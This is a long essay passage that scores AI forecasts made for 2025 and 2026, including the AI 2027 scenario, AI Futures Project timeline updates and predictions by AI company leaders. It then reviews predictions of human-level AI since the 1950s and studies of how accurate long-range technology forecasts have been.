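AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the first survey, also made separate predictions for 2026. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that by December AI would complete, at a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from just under five hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was clearly too low.

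Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published the scores in August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. The only harder task it might have managed was writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI had proved new results, but it might not have been able to explain them well enough.

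Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. This judgment depends on how early in the year AI reached them, because the count alone doesn't show a faster pace. Cotra had expected AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. Cotra did not automatically assign higher probabilities to more extreme events, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

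### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027 and includes many numerical predictions. In the scenario, unreliable personal assistants appear in mid-2025, and coding agents begin to change programmers' work. China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026, and during 2027 the leading company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

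Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors tried to choose what was most likely on the main points, including timing, but had to fill in details they thought unlikely. The scenario's dates are therefore closer to a mode than a median, so events could happen later than in the scenario and still match its authors' expectations.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used the outcomes to calculate how fast reality was moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, company valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation reached that level by October, six months after publication, so reality moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace on this measure.

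Across all the numerical predictions, they put the pace at about 65% in February 2026. In July they added a preliminary estimate of 75%.

In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 32. Stretching the timetable to 65% of the scenario's pace would move these points to about 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

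The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. At 58% the rise would begin in spring 2028, and at 84% in spring 2027. The authors think the category averages are the better guide.

They also found an error in the curve they had originally published to forecast task length. Progress was at 66% of the pace of that curve, but 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model.

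Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, Todd compares a predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company with about $65 billion for Anthropic. But the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

Cotra and the respondents to the AI Digest survey made the same two errors. Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025 and underestimated revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. Cotra noted that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

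The scenario was less accurate about politics and public opinion. By August 2026 China did not appear to have consolidated its AI projects, and the authors considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error.

The graded predictions also mostly cover the part of the scenario that sceptics find easiest to accept. The scenario's most disputed claim is that automated research will make progress much faster during 2027. Someone who rejects that claim could still have agreed with most of the predictions for 2025, so the accuracy of those predictions is only weak evidence for the claim.

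### How the authors' dates changed

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because of corrections to the original forecasting model, evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and early results from a new model.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The table gives the authors' median forecast dates for an "automated coder", which they define as AI so capable that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

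| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo had estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and he revised that to every 4 months. Ten doublings would take AI from 1.5-hour tasks to tasks of about nine working months. That takes 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one, so a small revision to a short-term trend moves a distant date by more than a year. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would have to handle from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. At the new rate, that brings the date forward another six months.

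In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

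which gives May 2028. The starting value matters a great deal. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as fast, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting value of 1.2, the same calculation gives a wait of 33 months, until spring 2029.

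The three authors agreed much more about the earliest plausible dates than about the latest. Their 10% dates for an automated coder fell between January and June 2027. Their 90% dates were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that these forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had not applied that assumption consistently before, so the August figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

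### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only an even chance of reaching that point before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

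The biggest single influence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

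They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

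Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so they are less independent than they look. That estimate is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI were responsible for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

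In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, argued that automating AI research would lead to very fast progress only if AI kept finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data, with each improvement helping to produce the next. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this would continue long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. He gave that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

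METR's report measures how much faster research is going now. Erdil doubts that the gains will keep producing further gains, so the report doesn't settle this disagreement.

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* makes a different objection, about AI's impact. It argues that organisations will take decades to restructure around AI and that this has barely begun even in software engineering, which adopted coding agents early. That could be true even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, provided it didn't also speed up the restructuring.

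### Dated claims by company leaders

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies are slightly too optimistic, and suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given pretty good predictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The 90% prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole. In October 2025, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. If that is right, the prediction was about a month late in those companies, which is well within Todd's range.

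Writing most of the code is also much easier than doing most of a programmer's work. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies only about twice as fast.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026. OpenAI's more general ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 but, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, struggled to gain widespread use. The prediction is hard to score as wrong because Altman wrote only that these things "might" happen.

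Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, but it wasn't. In January 2026, Cotra thought technical progress would basically stop if an AI company dismissed its technical staff and left the work to AI. Musk's deadline was about 20 months away, so extending it in the same proportion as Todd's rule would move it to April 2029.

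The rule therefore works reasonably well for the claims about coding. It is too loose to test long-range claims, because tripling five years adds a decade, while tripling six months adds only a year.

Two other predictions can be checked around the beginning of 2027. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, predicted in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) that within a year AI assistants would constantly work in the background and people would trust them to make decisions. In August, Cotra was unsure whether AI could organise a birthday party, which suggests that this was still some way off. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.

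These are well-known claims, and people tend to remember the boldest ones, especially when they fail, but some bold ones turn out well. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Distant dates after near-term surprises

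The progress in mathematics also changed some people's distant forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 in a July 2025 episode of the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

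If the chance of arrival in any given year, assuming it hasn't happened yet, stays constant, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 26% chance by 2030. Patel now puts the chance by 2030 above 50%, roughly double that or more, although one forecast was about AGI and the other about something closer to superintelligence.

Patel argues by analogy from mathematics to AI research. AI went from failing at school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. It did so largely by persisting and combining known ideas, with little sign that it could ask profound new questions. Patel thinks these abilities are even more useful in AI research, because laboratories mainly want methods that work and care less about why. The analogy's main weakness is that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas testing a new training method can take a great deal.

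In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed a commenter who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel agreed that current systems can't automate all white-collar work and said he had long argued that their inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness.

Erdil remains the sceptic in debates with Kokotajlo, but he too now expects full automation sooner. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought that full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, or 14 years away. If each forecast assumes the same chance of automation every year, that yearly chance rose from about 2.3% to about 4.8%.

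Distant forecasts don't always move in the same direction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, which was two years later than the forecast from a year before. Lifland's dates also moved later in 2025, before rapid progress in 2026 moved them earlier.

Erdil and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 will soon provide a first test of their disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil gives full automation of AI research about a 5% chance in 2027, a year without it would favour his view by only about two to one, while its arrival would favour Kokotajlo's by about ten to one.

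## Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Researchers began publishing predicted dates for human-level AI in the 1950s, and Erdil and Kokotajlo are among the latest of many people to do so. Many of the dates have passed, so forecasts made ten, twenty or even fifty years ahead can be compared with what happened.

### The founders' predictions

In a talk to operations researchers in November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed the talk, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the predictions. The table adds three later predictions by Simon and by Marvin Minsky, another founder.

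| Made | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 2026 at the latest |
| 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed date |
| 1957 | Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Did not happen |
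| 1960 (Simon) | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| 1961 (Minsky) | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | Not by Minsky's death in 2016 |
| 1967 (Minsky) | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so the 1990s | Not by then |

The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems are important, but OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, almost 59 years after the deadline, surely qualifies.

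All four of the 1957 predictions were about particular achievements. Simon also said that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date beyond "in a visible future".

Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better, so Simon may have meant the prediction literally. He was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do. His expectation about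 work in rough surroundings has held up, since AI researchers in 2023 still thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a house.

A more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not genuine. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

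The mathematician I. J. Good published several forecasts that show how one person's expectations changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he expected machines to transform science in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994. Between 1959 and 1970 his predicted date moved 15 years later, from about 1979 to about 1994, and each date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

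Early researchers had reasons for their optimism. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human thought. Some also thought they had nearly enough computing power. In 1961, Minsky considered it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

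Others in the 1960s were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, debated the AI pioneers Minsky and John McCarthy in 1961 and said he was "not at all converted". Most early AI papers gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that optimists were more motivated to write about the subject. The famous predictions may therefore be weak evidence of what the typical researcher expected.

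### Michie's poll of 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the one survey from the period. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human.

| Answer | Date implied | People |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 |
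| 20 years | 1992 | 17 |
| 50 years | 2022 | 19 |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 25 |

These figures come from a later survey paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which labels them as percentages. They add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Muehlhauser gives similar results as percentages: 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty years, and 42% for more than fifty.

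Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers to Michie's survey had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year predictions have since proved wrong, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2022. Only the people who said more than fifty years, the largest group, could still be right.

The median answer of fifty years may still prove a fairly good forecast. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, 58 years after 1972, the median will have been too short by about a seventh of the actual wait. If it arrives in 2050, the median will have been too short by more than a third. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too short by three quarters. But the median is imprecise, because the poll offered no option between twenty and fifty years, and Grace notes that people who expected 35 years may have rounded up.

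Respondents also considered whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Michie admitted that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, but he explained why early successes could mislead. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon operated in a simple, predictable environment, so its programmers could write a routine for every likely situation. A robot sent to the tobacconist's would have to cope with blocked stairs, locked doors and bad weather. People find such errands easy because they have practised the necessary skills all their lives, so they underestimate how hard the errands are for a machine.

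### Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists. They defined this as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than the one in the later AI Impacts surveys.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
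| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The groups' dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI were within four years of one another, but their dates for a 90% chance were up to 28 years apart. So people with very different views of AI nearly agreed about the near future and disagreed mainly about the distant future.

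The combined median of 2040 gives a lot of weight to people who had attended the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the answers. They were committed to building general AI and replied at the highest rate. The most-cited authors' median was 2050. The 90% dates also leave out the 16.5% of respondents who answered "never" at that level.

For the whole sample, the medians imply that the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 1% up to 2022, 3% from then to 2040, and 4.5% from 2040 to 2075. Individual answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey imply a similar rise.

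Respondents could also choose the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Only 40% included artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, while 48% included cognitive science. Even if their median date proves about right, many did not foresee the role of neural networks.

The median predicted wait fell from about fifty years in 1972 to about 27 in this poll, but the decline was not steady. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked for the earliest date by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

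### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 257 predictions about AI published since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a human's.

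Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If the source gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts he took the median. Some predictions were about systems slightly below or far above human level, and he left those dates as they were. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement about whether thirty years was the forecast or the outer limit. (The collection even includes a prediction of his own from 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, writes that he no longer stands by it.)

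Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That is a noticeable cluster, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside it, and Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence weak. They suggested that researchers may favor a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem relevant but is far enough off that nobody will prove it wrong during their careers.

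They also reported that experts and non-experts predicted much the same thing, with 34% and 39% of their predictions in the cluster. This comparison turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and not whether the person making it was an expert. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the "experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions:

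| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Futurists and people trying to build general AI were the most likely to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. Other AI researchers were about half as likely to do so, though the groups are small.

### The Maes–Garreau law

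Another common claim is that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people could copy their minds into computers and found that each date fell close to the predictor's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

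Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17% would have fallen within five years of it.

AI Impacts also checked whether young people predicted much longer waits than old people, as the law implies. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero, which is good evidence that the law doesn't hold for human-level AI. It could still hold for mind uploading, which would offer predictors a more direct way to escape death.

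### How the collection shapes the pattern

The predictions in the collection don't come from a representative sample of researchers. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The search found only three predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

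People who publicly predict a date for human-level AI may also be unusually excited about AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public predictions with surveys of similar people and finds that survey respondents gave dates about a decade later, though the difference varied widely. Counting a survey as one prediction makes the problem worse, because all of Michie's respondents together then get no more weight than one enthusiast.

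AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing surveys, duplicates, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also replaced Armstrong's method of coding dates, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The new method recorded the first year in which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median became 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's coding.

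Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for human-level AI. But all six from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The early public predictions seem to have been unusually optimistic, unlike Michie's poll from the same era.

Armstrong and Sotala had also argued that recent predictions were probably no better than old ones, because the 15 that had already failed put AI about as many years away as the whole collection did. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year predictions and one of the thirty-year predictions have. Ten-year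 predictions are then half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter than the rest, and if they aren't, the recent predictions must differ from the old ones.

### Receding and approaching dates

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' expected wait for human-level AI shortened between 2016 and 2023. The 2016 median for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. If that distance had stayed fixed, the 2023 median would have been 2068, but it was 2047. Sarma and colleagues found a similar shift in prediction markets and computing-power models, but this isn't fully independent confirmation, because forecasters who use these methods have all seen the same new AI systems.

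Individual forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Based on its reading of an old forecast, the AI Futures Project puts Kokotajlo's 2018 median at perhaps 2070. His median is now around 2030.

The 2023 median was nevertheless 24 years away, inside the old cluster of 16 to 25 years. A single forecast of "about twenty years" can come from habit or from careful analysis, and only a series of forecasts from the same person can show whether the predicted date changes in response to events.

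A predicted date that keeps receding is not necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. If forecasters think human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, their median date moves back by a year for every year that passes without it. But the longer it fails to arrive, the less plausible their original estimate of that chance becomes. On this assumption, a forecaster who expected a median wait of twenty years in 1957 would have given only a 9% chance that human-level AI would still not exist at the end of 2026. For a forecaster who expected a median wait of fifty years in 1972, the chance was 47%. Researchers who started with the shorter wait should have lengthened it as the decades passed, unless new progress gave them a reason not to. Muehlhauser thinks that many did become more cautious in the 1970s, when they saw how hard the problem was.

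The long wait was also partly due to how early researchers thought of human-level AI. They expected a chess champion to be close to a general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Someone who expected human-level AI to arrive with champion-level chess would have been wrong even if they had predicted the right year for chess. Modern forecasters face a similar problem when they use benchmarks to predict when AGI will arrive, because a system may reach the chosen score and still lack abilities that people had assumed would come with it.

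## Technology and political forecasts scored after five to thirty years

Human-level AI has not arrived, so every failed prediction of when it would arrive has so far been too early. Forecasts about other technologies and about politics can miss in either direction, and many are old enough to score. Researchers who checked collections of long-range technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. The rates vary partly because the researchers defined success differently.

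### A margin of 30%

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those eleven or more years ahead.

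Each forecast named the year of an event. Fye and colleagues counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of that year. For forecasts made in 1990, this margin was a year and a half for an event predicted for 1995 (mid-1993 to mid-1996) and six years for an event predicted for 2010 (2004 to 2016).

Distant forecasts therefore had more room for error in years, but the success rate still fell by almost two thirds as the horizon lengthened. If errors had grown in proportion to the horizon, so that twenty-year forecasts missed by four times as many years as five-year ones, the success rate would have been the same at every horizon. Either the errors grew faster than the horizon, or a larger share of the distant events never happened. A rule that allowed two years of error at every horizon would almost certainly have shown a steeper fall.

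Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. This is evidence against the idea that technology forecasters are generally too optimistic about dates. It doesn't test Amara's law, because the result combines all time horizons. If near forecasts were mostly too early and distant ones mostly too late, as the law implies, the errors could still split evenly overall.

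Counting early and late forecasts also leaves out the size of their errors. A twenty-year forecast can be at most twenty years too late, since the event can't have happened before someone predicted it, but it can be too early by any amount. The forecasts can therefore be many years too early on average even if as many were too late as too early.

### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the list after the century ended. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but the share was below about half in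 each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, materials and health.

If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were about right on computers and badly overconfident on everything else. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling and their capabilities rising steadily by 1967, and both trends continued for decades.

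Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory did a similar exercise with military technology. They took 81 forecasts for around 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four rating each one. A technology counted as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, if someone was selling one, or if a military was using one experimentally.

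The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is statistically significant and matches Albright's result for an earlier set of forecasts. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

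Kott and Perconti describe their 0.76 as far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the two figures come from different scoring rules. For a forecast made in 1996 about a technology in 2020, a horizon of 24 years, the 30% rule allows an error of about seven years in either direction.

| The technology arrives in | Within 30% of the horizon (2013 to 2027) | Available by 2020 |
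|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Wrong | Right |
| 2016 | Right | Right |
| 2024 | Right | Wrong |
| Never | Wrong | Wrong |

Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast counts as correct even if the technology arrived fifteen years early, so a forecaster who greatly underestimated the pace of progress would get a perfect score. This may partly explain the high score for information technology. Under such a rule, the 2022 tournament forecasters' underestimates of software would have counted as correct and their overestimates of industrial plant as wrong.

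Nearly all the errors the two studies could detect were overestimates, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 or 2020 can fail only if it doesn't. A few military forecasts could have erred in the other direction, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Neither study counted technologies that arrived without being forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most profound limitation, and it prevents their study from testing the half of Amara's law that says people underestimate the long run.

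The studies of forecasts for 2000 and 2020 also had no short-range forecasts for comparison. They show that some forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead came true, especially those about information technology, but not how much accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead.

Kott and Perconti also cite a smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, who in 2011 revisited 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13. This design can reveal both expected events that didn't happen and unexpected events that did, but the overall accuracy of 72% doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

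### Forecasts too vague to score

Muehlhauser, who reviewed old predictions of human-level AI, also looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts on any subject tend to be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), he concluded that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts. He found no large and varied collection of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead that avoided the basic problems he listed.

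The most common problem is vagueness. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another forecast from the same year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program counts as one.

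Old forecasts also seldom state a probability, which makes it hard to judge whether the forecaster was overconfident. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they claimed to be 90% sure, but not if they claimed to be 50% sure. Unless the forecasts are compared with a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Since hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, forecasters had little reason to try hard.

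Open Philanthropy tried to fill the gap by commissioning a follow-up from Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts. Mullins completed it in 2018, using the 30% rule and treating every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. This often produced strange scores. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, about three percentage points higher. But employment had already reached 55% in 1985, and the earliest date accepted under the 30% rule was mid-1986, so the forecast was scored as wrong.

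Mullins's collection gives timing errors in years, which could in principle show whether forecasts were too early or too late. But a forecast about spacecraft tracking stations in 1985 has an error of 13 years because the stations already had the predicted antennas in 1972. Many forecasts that weren't about timing, such as statements that something would not happen, have an error of zero. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks other researchers could rescore the forecasts.

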